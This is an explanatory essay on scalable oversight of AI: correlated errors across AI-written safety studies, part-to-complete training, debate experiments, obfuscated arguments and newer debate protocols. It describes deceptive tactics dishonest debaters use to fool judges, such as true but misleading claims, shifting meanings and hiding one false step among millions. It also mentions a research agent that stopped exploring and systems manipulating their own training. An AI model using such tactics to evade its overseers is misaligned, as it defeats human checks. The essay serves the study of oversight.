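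The agent's own AI reviewer had noticed the same gap and objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing better exists. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. The agent had rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never tried a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Detecting the faulty combination did little good because the agent didn't go back and change its research plan. Kirgis and colleagues note that their instructions may have contributed, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not abandon the question.

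Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had worked on the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Several of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A second run on the tabular-data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced most of the same failures.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

In the cases so far, a careful reader of the whole could point to a mistake, such as a missing deadline or a conclusion that doesn't follow. Probabilities can combine badly even when there is no such mistake.

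Bowkis and colleagues consider an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. They imagine that AI agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the system is safe. If the papers are treated as independent, danger looks very unlikely. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all fail.

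Suppose each study has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. If their errors are independent, all ten are wrong with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that the studies share an assumption with a 5% chance of being false, and that they are all wrong if it is. For each study's error rate to stay at 10%, its chance *q* of being wrong when the assumption is true must satisfy

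0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10,

which makes q about 5.3%. All ten studies are then wrong with a probability of

0.05 + 0.95 × q¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

| | Independent errors | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given study is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of wrong studies | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 65% | 45% |
| Chance that six or more are wrong | 0.015% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |

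An auditor who examines one study at a time finds the same error rate in both columns. Whether the shared assumption helps or hurts the overseer depends on how she uses the studies. If her argument needs all ten to be right, as a proof needs all its steps, the shared assumption raises the chance of that from 35% to 55%. If she relies on the studies to back one another up, it makes all ten being wrong 500 million times more likely.

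Suppose she starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and all ten studies conclude that it is safe. If their errors are independent, she should now put the chance that it is unsafe at about one in 3.5 billion. With the shared assumption, the studies could realistically agree in two ways. If the system is safe, the assumption holds and every study is right with probability 0.95 × (1 − q)¹⁰, or about 55%. If the system is unsafe, the assumption is false and every study is wrong with probability 5%. She should therefore put the chance that the system is unsafe at 5/(5 + 55), or about 8%. A single study would have left it at 10%, so the other nine lower it by only about 2 percentage points.

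### Where shared errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlated uncertainty, meaning uncertainty shared between results so that they tend to be wrong together. The first is the AI agents, which may share weights, training data and a training process. If they were all trained with the same flawed reward model, they will all inherit its flaws. The second is the human reviewers, who may share blind spots. The third is the research process, in which studies reuse one another's assumptions, methods and concepts.

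Human research has some of these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse in automated research, because copies of one model are more alike than people are, and because they can produce many more papers, which leaves more possible connections to overlook.

Past results may not reveal a shared weakness. In the example with the shared assumption, if one study turns out to be wrong, any other has a 53% chance of being wrong too. An overseer could notice this pattern only if she had past cases where the assumption failed and someone later discovered the errors. The pattern can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that AI systems can't manipulate their own training. If a new system learns to do this, those papers could all become unreliable at once, even if their errors had been unrelated before.

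Checking the studies two at a time isn't enough either. Imagine 100 equally likely outcomes for studies A, B and C:

| What happens | Number of outcomes |
|---|---|
| None is wrong | 72 |
| Only A is wrong | 9 |
| Only B is wrong | 9 |
| Only C is wrong | 9 |
| All three are wrong | 1 |

Each study is wrong in 10 of the 100 outcomes. Any two are both wrong in one outcome, as they would be if they were independent, since 10% of 10% is 1%. But three independent studies would all be wrong only 0.1% of the time, and these are all wrong 1% of the time, because whenever two are wrong, the third is too. Checking the studies in pairs misses this, much as pairwise checks missed the contradiction in the earlier timetable with three tasks and two days.

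### Why existing methods struggle to combine probabilities

According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods assume that combining the results of subtasks is straightforward. In debate, for example, the debaters break a claim into subclaims that form a deductive argument. If every subclaim is true and the claim follows from them, the judge can accept it. In a safety assessment, a subtask instead returns a probability, such as a 90% chance that a study's conclusion is right. Ten such probabilities can all be correct without determining the probability of the overall conclusion, as the two columns of the ten-study table show.

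A debater who looks for a false subclaim will therefore find none. He has to attack how his opponent combined the figures, which only some versions of debate allow. In iterated amplification, the person who combines the answers sees "90%" ten times and has to think to ask what the studies have in common. In recursive reward modelling, the user might ask AI assistants to look for shared assumptions, but assistants with the same training may overlook the same ones.

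These methods allow questions about correlation, but they include no procedure to ensure that someone asks the right ones and no way to confirm the answers. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that a method for safety assessments must model the correlations accurately, and they call for researchers to develop and test one.

### The part-to-complete hypothesis

Mai and colleagues propose a training method that depends on good parts making a good whole. A *planner*, an AI system more capable than people, splits a hard task into subtasks. A second AI system, of roughly human ability and trained to follow human values, solves each subtask and judges the solution. The planner combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward is its correctness score plus the scores the second system gave the parts. Nobody judges whether the whole result is in line with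 human values.

The method relies on what Mai and colleagues call the *part-to-complete generalisation* hypothesis, that the alignment of the subtask solutions generalises to the complete solution. They don't claim that this follows logically, and their restaurant example shows that it doesn't. They hope the planner will learn what people want from feedback on the parts, and will apply what it learned when it combines the parts. They expect the hypothesis to hold to some extent but say researchers still have to test it.

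The cases in this section rule out the stronger claim that judging the parts is enough to judge the whole. The correct and misleading accounts of Amy's story contain the same true statements, and the ten studies have the same individual error rates whether or not they share an assumption. An evaluator that sees only the parts, however capable, must give the same verdict on both versions of each case.

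These cases don't refute the hypothesis as a prediction about what a trained planner will do. The misleading accounts were deliberate, and the agents that wrote the rejected papers had not gone through this training. The office-work study doesn't test it either. Its model did become better at keeping track of requirements, but its final training rewarded it for the finished state of each task, so it received feedback on the whole task.

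Even if the hypothesis is true of a particular planner, an overseer who sees only the parts cannot know this. Mai and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a non-expert gives feedback on the parts of a task that requires expertise. An expert could then judge the complete solutions and measure how far the good behaviour carried over.

They also suggest limiting how the planner may combine parts. In the restaurant example, a ban on nested loops would block the bad program, which loops through every person and, for each one, every restaurant that person likes. But a program with a single loop could still book each person's first choice, making six reservations where one would do. Another suggestion is to avoid making subtasks too simple, because that moves more of the difficulty into the step that combines them, which nobody judges.

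### Checking the combination separately

An overseer can treat the combining step as a separate subtask. She gives a checker the client's request, the results of the parts and the proposed conclusion, and asks whether the conclusion follows from the results and meets the request. A checker who knew the client wanted to act before contracts renewed would have a reason to ask for the dates.

A language model told to check every part of a claim may still not do it well. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied claims in which the most prominent part is true but the parts don't fit together. Suppose a trial reports that 40% of patients improved on a drug and 40% improved on a placebo. The claim "40% of patients improved on the drug, which therefore beat the placebo" begins with a correct figure and draws a false conclusion. The researchers made about 200 such claims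 from each of three kinds of evidence (clinical-trial reports, scientific tables and charts) and compared them with ordinary false claims, in which a single number or name was wrong.

All eight commercial models tested rejected a smaller share of the badly combined claims than of the ordinary false ones. GPT-5.4 rejected 94% of the ordinary false claims about clinical trials and 89% of the badly combined ones. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rejection rate fell from 87% to 61%. A few of the other drops were no larger than the sampling error of about three percentage points.

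The researchers then gave the models extra help. Listing the relevant facts separately didn't consistently improve the results. Statements of how the facts combine did help with the clinical trials and tables, and a full set that included the correct conclusions brought the models close to a perfect score there. With charts, even the full set only brought accuracy back to where it had been without help. These statements were reliable because the researchers had used them to construct the claims. An overseer would have to get them from the AI system whose work she is checking, and they could be wrong.

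Liu and colleagues also told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list every subclaim before deciding. Depending on the acceptance rule that came with this instruction, the model became stricter or more lenient with true and false claims alike, but it didn't get better at telling them apart. Telling a model to check each part is therefore a poor substitute for checking how the parts fit together.

When the complete work is too large to read, Mai and colleagues suggest that a judge could review a summary of it. The judge might notice from a summary that the agent booked 18 tables. But a summary can omit the fact that matters, as when the agent left out the activity of other software. NLForge, which checks programs by having language models summarise their components, has the same weakness. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), which introduces NLForge, warns that summaries that omit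 conditions or generalise too far can amplify errors instead of correcting them.

### Mapping what the results have in common

A *Bayesian belief network* is a dependency graph with probabilities attached. Each point has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the points with arrows into it. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Bloomfield and Rushby to use such networks in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

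Ten studies that can each be right or wrong have 2¹⁰ possible combinations of results, so an overseer would need 1,023 probabilities to describe them all. If she knows that one shared assumption is the only connection between the studies, she needs just 21. One is the probability that the assumption is true, and the other 20 are each study's chance of being right if the assumption is true and if it is false. She can also use the network to see where further work would be useful. If a test of the assumption reduces its chance of being false from 5% to 1%, the chance that all ten studies are wrong also falls to about 1%, whereas adding a hundred more studies that rely on the same assumption would leave the chance that they are all wrong at 5%.

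The network accounts only for the shared assumptions that the overseer knows about. If the studies share a second assumption that nobody has written down, the network's calculation will be wrong because it assumes the resulting errors are independent, much as the barrier estimate assumed the height and the price were unrelated. Someone also has to estimate the 5%, which is a rough judgement, and a few past cases may not be enough to settle it. And a result that depends on ten yes-or-no assumptions needs a table with 1,024 rows, unless the overseer can simplify how they interact.

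### Fewer results that carry more information

An overseer has fewer correlations to work out if she relies on fewer results. She could ask an AI agent to pick the most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that she would then have to trust the agent's judgement.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a different approach, which they call *compactification*. From time to time, an agent would produce a small number of new research outputs that capture the findings of a large body of work. A separate agent would read only these outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The new outputs would score higher if its predictions were better, and developers could train agents to raise that score. People would then have less to read and fewer correlations to model. The researchers list this as an idea for future research and report no test of it.

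The score can mislead when the original papers share an error. If all ten rest on the same false assumption, a summary that repeats it will predict their conclusions very well. New outputs that challenge the assumption could score worse, even though they would be more useful to the overseer.

In the ten-study example, the overseer's doubt was about 8% after all ten studies agreed that the system was safe. Suppose she adds one more study, also with a 10% error rate, that doesn't rely on the shared assumption and is independent of the others. If it agrees, her doubt falls to about 1%. If she instead adds ten more studies that do rely on the assumption, and they also agree, her doubt rises to about 13%. If twenty studies each make their own mistakes about 5% of the time, at least one would probably have disagreed, so complete agreement is a sign that they may all have failed for the same reason.

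## Why can a flaw be known to exist and still not be found?

A debate finds a flaw only if a debater knows which part of the argument to challenge. In the prime-counting example, Bob knew this because he knew the true count in every range. When researchers at OpenAI had people play the debate game, they encountered arguments whose flaws neither side could locate, and came to think this might also limit iterated amplification.

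### Physics debates between people

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people act out debates to see which rules favoured honesty (*Writeup*). Debaters who understood physics played the part of capable AI systems, and judges without that knowledge played the overseers. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, including one about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes.

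Free-text debates fell short of this, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or return to the most persuasive part of their case. The team therefore split the debate into rounds. In each round, the debaters support their answers with a few short claims and object to each other's claims. The next round covers only one disputed claim. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round.

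These rules reduced the debate to a check of one small piece, and dishonest debaters exploited the dependencies between pieces. In one tactic, they made claims that were each correct but misleading together. The honest debater had to attack one of the claims, and none was false. In *Debate update*, a post from December 2020, Barnes and Christiano explain that they added a question to each round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have claimed in that round. The honest debater can choose to debate that question instead. In the flood-barrier estimate, Bob could accept the height and the price but dispute that this price applies to a wall of this height.

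Another tactic relied on ambiguous words. A debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If the term includes the air, the displacement doesn't change. The debater could choose the meaning after seeing which step his opponent attacked.

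The remedy was *cross-examination*. The experimenters would save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and its opponent could later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate has taken since, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The opponent then knows which step to attack if the copy answers consistently, or can show the judge the contradiction if it answers differently when asked again.

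Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters used backtracking instead. When an answer surprised the opponent, the debate returned to the point where the disputed term first appeared, and the opponent could change his answers and choices since then. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could have sent the debate back repeatedly. In another version, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the question.

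### Two claims of which exactly one is false

Debaters are often unsure, so the rules also had to allow probabilities. Suppose Alice argues that if claims A and B are both true, Bob's answer is wrong. Bob has other good reasons for his answer, so he is confident that A and B are not both true, but he doesn't know which is false. He can only give each claim, taken on its own, a 50% chance of being true.

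| | Both true | Only A true | Only B true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Bob believes | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two separate estimates of 50%, treated as independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The separate estimates leave out Bob's certainty that A and B are not both true. Barnes and Christiano therefore had both debaters answer each of Alice's questions assuming that her answers to the earlier ones were right. Bob then gives A a 50% chance, and gives B a 0% chance if A is true. Multiplying the two gives a 0% chance that both are true.

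The information lost grows with the number of claims. If Bob knows that exactly one of ten claims is false, but has no idea which, he has to give each one a 90% chance of being true. Treated as independent, these estimates imply a 35% chance that all ten are true. If he instead estimates each claim assuming the earlier ones are true, his answers are 9/10 for the first, 8/9 for the second, and so on down to 1/2 for the ninth and 0 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives the correct probability that all ten are true, which is zero.

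The scoring had to change too. If Alice gives a claim a 99.99% chance when the honest figure is 98%, she looks better than Bob 98% of the time, so a rule that counts wins would train debaters to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano instead used a logarithmic score of how much evidence the outcome provided for one debater's figures over the other's. On this scale, Alice gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so exaggerating lowers her score by about 0.09 on average.

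Conditioning lets Bob state that the argument contains a flaw, but it doesn't help him find the flaw. Under another of the rules, a debater had to give up a small part of his score to choose the next branch. A debater who knew where the flaw was could do this several times, reach it and win the points back, while a debater attacking a sound argument would only lose points. The rule depends on a debater knowing where the flaw is, so it can't help when neither does.

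### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes came across such a case while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could argue from Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) that it squirts further from one pipe. The principle holds only if no energy is lost, so friction couldn't explain the difference. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

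Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but only a few of the many steps are flawed, neither knows which, and a search would probably miss them. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

In the prime-counting game, a debater who knows only the true total can fail to find an error. In this version, adapted from an example by Barnes and colleagues, both sides can count exactly in small ranges but only estimate in large ones. They know the true total for one large range, made up of 1,024 small ones, and Alice claims eight primes too many. At each split, she divides the excess evenly between the halves. Bob can't tell which half is wrong, because his estimates are less precise than the difference. He chooses blindly ten times and reaches a small range he can count. At most eight of the 1,024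 small ranges contain one of Alice's extra primes, so the chance that he has reached one of them is below 1%, and he will probably find that her count for the range is correct.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play could require more computation than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language, and that doing so was hard to tell from honest play.

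### Denying the factors of a number

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Bob, who is honest, can show that it does without finding one.

A smaller number shows how this is possible. If an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 isn't prime. The calculation proves that 91 has smaller factors but doesn't reveal that they are 7 and 13. Bob applies a test of this general kind to RSA-2048 and supports it with two claims:

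- a certain lemma is true;
- the lemma implies that the test is always right when it reports that a number has factors.

Alice picks some number X and also makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X;
- it has no prime factor above X.

Her claims together imply that it has no factors, so Bob knows that at least one of them is false. To win, he has to choose one of the two ranges, then one half of that range, and so on. If he could always tell which half contained a factor, about 2,000 choices would lead him to it. He would then have factored RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

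*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same trick with many ranges at once. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are wrong, however many ranges she uses, so with a million ranges a single random challenge has at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of finding a wrong one.

Alice can also copy Bob's complaint, saying that his proof must contain a mistake she can't find and pointing out that he says the same about hers. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would fool a judge in the case of RSA-2048, because Bob's proof is short. A mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor, so Alice's failure to find a mistake is evidence for Bob. They worry instead about arguments where the two sides look more alike.

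### Four supporting claims, exactly one of them false

They also give a method in formal logic for defending any false claim. The statement P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q" and is false only when P is true and Q is false.

Let F be the false claim that a three-metre flood wall would be high enough. Alice picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, such as that the river bed was as deep in the year of the worst flood as it is today. She then claims both A and A ⇒ F, which together imply F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the false one is A ⇒ F, because F is false. Otherwise it is A. Bob doesn't know whether A is true, so he doesn't know which claim to attack.

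Alice supports each of these claims in turn with the help of another uncertain statement. She uses B for the first and C for the second, which gives her four claims at the ends of the branches:

1. B ⇒ A
2. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
3. C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
4. (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1 and 2 together imply A, and claims 3 and 4 together imply A ⇒ F. The table covers every possible case.

| Case | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 |
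|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

In the first row, for example, A is true, so claims 1 and 2 both end in a true statement and can't be false. A ⇒ F is false and C is true, so claim 3 is false because it goes from a true statement to a false one. Claim 4 is true because it starts from claim 3. In the third row, A is false and B is true, which makes claim 1 false. A ⇒ F is true because A is false, so claims 3 and 4 are both true.

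If A, B and C are independent, the four rows are equally likely, so each claim has a 75% chance of being true. Alice can keep splitting claims to any depth. Splitting a true claim produces two true claims, while splitting a false one produces exactly one false claim. If she starts with a false claim, after 20 levels she has 1,048,576 claims, of which one is false. Bob has to admit that any claim he looks at is more than 99.9999% likely to be true.

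The method fails if Bob can tell whether the uncertain statements are true. If he knew that A was true, he would go straight to the half containing claims 3 and 4. The formulas also grow longer at every level, so nobody would argue like this in practice.

In ordinary language, Barnes and Christiano suggest looking for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help the case if the judge assumes it. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies his answer, then repeats the procedure for each part. Eventually he either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to easily defend something false.

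They reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each example, it is unclear at the early branches which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by checking every claim.

### Why an honest argument looks the same

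Suppose the judge sees a long argument in which every step matters. One debater says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument. The other disagrees but can't point to a specific flaw. The judge sees the same dispute whether the argument is honest or obfuscated.

Spot checks hardly help, because they seldom catch a lone flaw. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or obfuscated. If she tests 1,000 of its 1,048,576 claims at random and finds nothing wrong, her confidence that it is sound should rise only from 50% to about 50.02%.

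The judge could rule against every long argument that depends on all of its steps, but she would then reject honest ones too. An expert often reaches a conclusion by a short route, using concepts and instincts a layperson doesn't have. To convince a lay judge, the expert has to justify those instincts or take a longer route without them. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to that standard in a reasonable time, using steps a layperson can check.

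An instinct from long experience is particularly hard to justify. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan in April 2021, Barnes imagined a debater who says that conservation of energy is usually a better way to approach a physics problem than adding up forces, because that approach has worked on past problems. To defend this, the debater could claim that it worked on the first half of his training examples and on the second half, and invite his opponent to challenge either claim. But an AI system that learned the rule during training probably has no record of how it performed on each example. An honest debater then can't defend his claims in detail, and his opponent can't locate an error in them.

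Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of two honest arguments for comparison. The first already had about 30 claims, with fewer than half of its branches complete. At the ends of those branches, the debaters hardly disagreed. The widest gap was between about 100% and 96%, so the judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

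The second was about three icebergs. It had more than 20 claims, and only one branch had reached a point a judge could decide. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had looked at the ninth claim, because its author hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. The debater would have had to backtrack and restructure that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air. This is the deepest kind of backtracking, in which the decomposition has to change. A judge who sees only one path can't distinguish a true answer with a badly planned argument from a false answer, so in a debate the honest side would be penalized for the poor plan.

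### What debaters with limited computing power can prove

The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues and its extension to NEXP both assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have that. They had hoped that an AI system's clever internal shortcuts would be enough, and that a debate could explain a small part of them to the judge without anyone having to write down the whole argument.

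They now considered that hope too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, they wrote, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. For debaters that run in polynomial time, those conclusions fall in the class MA, named after Merlin and Arthur. In MA, Merlin writes a complete proof of reasonable length and Arthur checks it using some random choices, so debate can establish nothing that a written proof couldn't.

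Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only an AI system can judge, and that each of these divides into 1,000 smaller steps that a person can judge. A full record that a person could check has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice writes out the 1,000 smaller steps within it, so the record has only 2,000 steps. But if Bob knows that one of her original steps is wrong but not which one, he has to ask for the details of all 1,000. That brings the record back to about a million steps, so the recursion saves nothing, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out.

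Two kinds of argument remain trustworthy. One is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw by searching. The other is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if it contains many flaws, so a random search would probably find one. Debate would still be useful for both kinds, because they can be too long for an unaided person to check, given that training an AI system may involve far more computation than a person could follow. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

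### The counterpart in amplification

Iterated amplification has no opponent trying to deceive, but a person can choose a bad decomposition by accident. In the comments on *Debate update*, Barnes described the equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a large number is prime, and it is actually the product of two primes. They divide the possible factors into a million ranges and ask copies of a model whether each range contains a factor. No copy can find out, so a copy trained to give the most likely answer will say no, which is right for at least 999,998 ranges. The person combines the answers correctly and concludes that the number is prime, and the model then learns this false conclusion. The copies could have given the right answer if the person had asked for a test that doesn't require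 finding factors.

The two trees look alike to an overseer who sees only the top levels, since each consists of plausible answers that support a conclusion. Barnes worried that overseers can't always tell them apart without expanding the whole tree. If the copies reported that they didn't know an answer, the person could backtrack and divide the question differently. But a model can report this only if it recognises the limits of its knowledge, and a very high success rate on the separate questions gives it little reason to.

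### Could the judge tell them apart after all?

Obfuscated arguments may look suspicious. They have to spread a small chance of error over a great many claims, and a commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that this may be possible only in circumstances a judge could learn to recognise. Such an argument is easy to write when the claims can divide up the possible factors of a number, but an obfuscated attack on a test for primes may be much harder to write. Another commenter on the post distinguished weaker cases, such as a request for the best plan, where more thought gradually turns up better answers. The judge could then give one debater more computing time and see whether the result changes. This would not help much with factoring, because even a great deal of extra work usually finds nothing.

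The difficulty is that the judge, not just the expert, has to see what is suspicious. A commenter on *Debate update* proposed a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but expected the reasons for calling an argument obfuscated to be hard to defend, because they often come down to a feeling that one approach makes a problem messier than another. She told Filan that she might notice something odd in an argument about mechanics, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics.

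The honest debater could also make his argument robust, in the sense above, by offering several independent lines of evidence, so that one mistake wouldn't defeat it. In the debate about the two pipes, for instance, the perpetual-motion argument is simpler than the one from Bernoulli's principle, and a judge might reasonably prefer it. But the judge would then be weighing two whole arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Alice can also produce several obfuscated arguments for her side, so the judge can learn little from the number of arguments.

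The lines of evidence must also actually be independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by someone who doesn't work on debate, highlights a limitation that a newer debate protocol's designers admit. The protocol relies on independent evidence at one point, but its own queries can't verify that independence. The ten safety studies discussed earlier, which shared an assumption, show how evidence can look independent when it isn't.

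A third suggestion is to have both debaters write out their whole arguments at the start, in language the judge understands, and let each quote the other's text. If Bob says a passage lacks support, Alice has to quote the sentences that support it. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she would run a debate in practice. But it limits the judge to arguments short enough to write down, so it doesn't go beyond MA.

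With the full texts available, an overseer may not need a debate. She could check every step with a model trained to imitate a human checker. The model would have to be extremely accurate, because in an argument of a million steps, even one false alarm per 1,000 sound steps would hide a real flaw among about 1,000 mistaken objections.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. In a comment that year, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide a task recursively.

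### How much the experiments established

There is little evidence that people can construct such arguments at will. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written a number of arguments, looked them over and judged that someone could become good at it with practice. When asked in the comments on *Debate update* whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, she said the team hadn't tested this systematically. A different physicist might find, within an hour, a flaw that the argument's own author can't.

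The post also gives examples instead of win rates, so it doesn't show how often obfuscation beats an honest debater. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* had invited outsiders to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters, before judges with five minutes to assess the final round. That design could have produced a win rate. In free-text debates, Barnes and Christiano found the value of obfuscation less clear, because a dishonest debater already has easier tactics, such as ambiguity and changing the subject.

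Results with people might not carry over to AI systems. Barnes suspected that AI models might be able to use the strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it. In a discussion of the 2025 protocol, Irving still hoped to see more debates with human participants, as well as datasets built to probe obfuscated arguments.

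## Can a debate be judged correctly without finding the flaw?

An obfuscated argument defeats an honest debater because the rules make him attack one step, and he can't tell which step is wrong. Researchers have since tried two changes to the rules. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out her whole argument so that Bob can find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be right, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

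### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In the paper's basic game, Alice carries out a task of T steps by following written instructions and records the result of every step. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong and the earlier results it uses. The judge checks only that step against those results. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

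An honest Bob can always find a flaw if there is one, because there are only T steps to check. An honest Alice is safe however much computing power Bob has, because her record contains no wrong step for him to name.

Some steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a serious flaw. The AI systems predict what people would say, and the judge asks real people only about the disputed step, so the number of questions to people stays the same however long the task is. For a task of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T. With a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest debater does roughly 20 times the work of the task itself, ignoring constant factors.

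People disagree about many such questions, so in a second version Alice answers them with probabilities. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and her instructions are to exclude studies with clear flaws. For one study, she estimates that 75% of people would call it flawed. She and Bob then draw a random number that neither controls, which determines whether the rest of the review treats the study as flawed. If Bob disputes the 75%, the debate stops and the judge asks a sample of people whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if their answers are close enough to her estimate.

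This works only if small errors in the probabilities can't change the final result much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the task to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if the probability of every human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K × δ. An average passes this test. If everyone in a survey becomes one percentage point more likely to say yes, the expected share of yes answers rises by one point, so K is 1. Determining whether the number of yes answers is odd or even fails badly, because changing a single answer reverses the result.

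The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so the method saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T. For some tasks, K is about as large as T. Even when K is small, the judge may need many answers. With K = 1, the protocol's sample size is about 20 million answers for a game that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, though a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theorem describes how the number of answers grows with the length of the task, and isn't a guide to how many would be needed in practice.

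Because the method gives up recursion, it can no longer examine only a small part of a large argument. In the earlier example of an AI system that takes 1,000 steps, each made up of 1,000 smaller ones, Alice has to write out all one million smaller steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their later work on prover-estimator debate, give the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. The system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The theorem also doesn't establish what happens when people consistently get certain questions wrong.

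Two debaters are needed because the PCP theorem and similar results about a single prover don't hold for calculations that can consult a black box, such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for classes of such calculations where one prover is enough.

### One round of prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate brings recursion back. Alice is the *prover*, who divides claims, and Bob is the *estimator*, who gives probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version of the protocol in July 2026. Before the first round, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has five steps:

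1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She divides the claim into q subclaims. A rule gives the answer to the claim once the answers to the subclaims are known, for example "true if all of them are true".
3. Bob gives a *joint probability distribution*, which is a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
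4. A computer draws one combination from Bob's distribution, applies the rule, and compares the result with Bob's earlier probability for the claim.
5. Alice picks one subclaim as the claim for the next round. Bob's probability for it is whatever his distribution implies.

Let p be Bob's earlier probability, and let m be 1 if the drawn answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. Alice's reward for the round is

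weight × s × (m − p),

where s is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". On average, she gains when Bob's new figures contradict his old one in the direction she named, and she loses when they contradict it in the other direction. After d rounds, the claim is small enough for a person to judge. Alice names a direction once more, and the person's verdict takes the place of m. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

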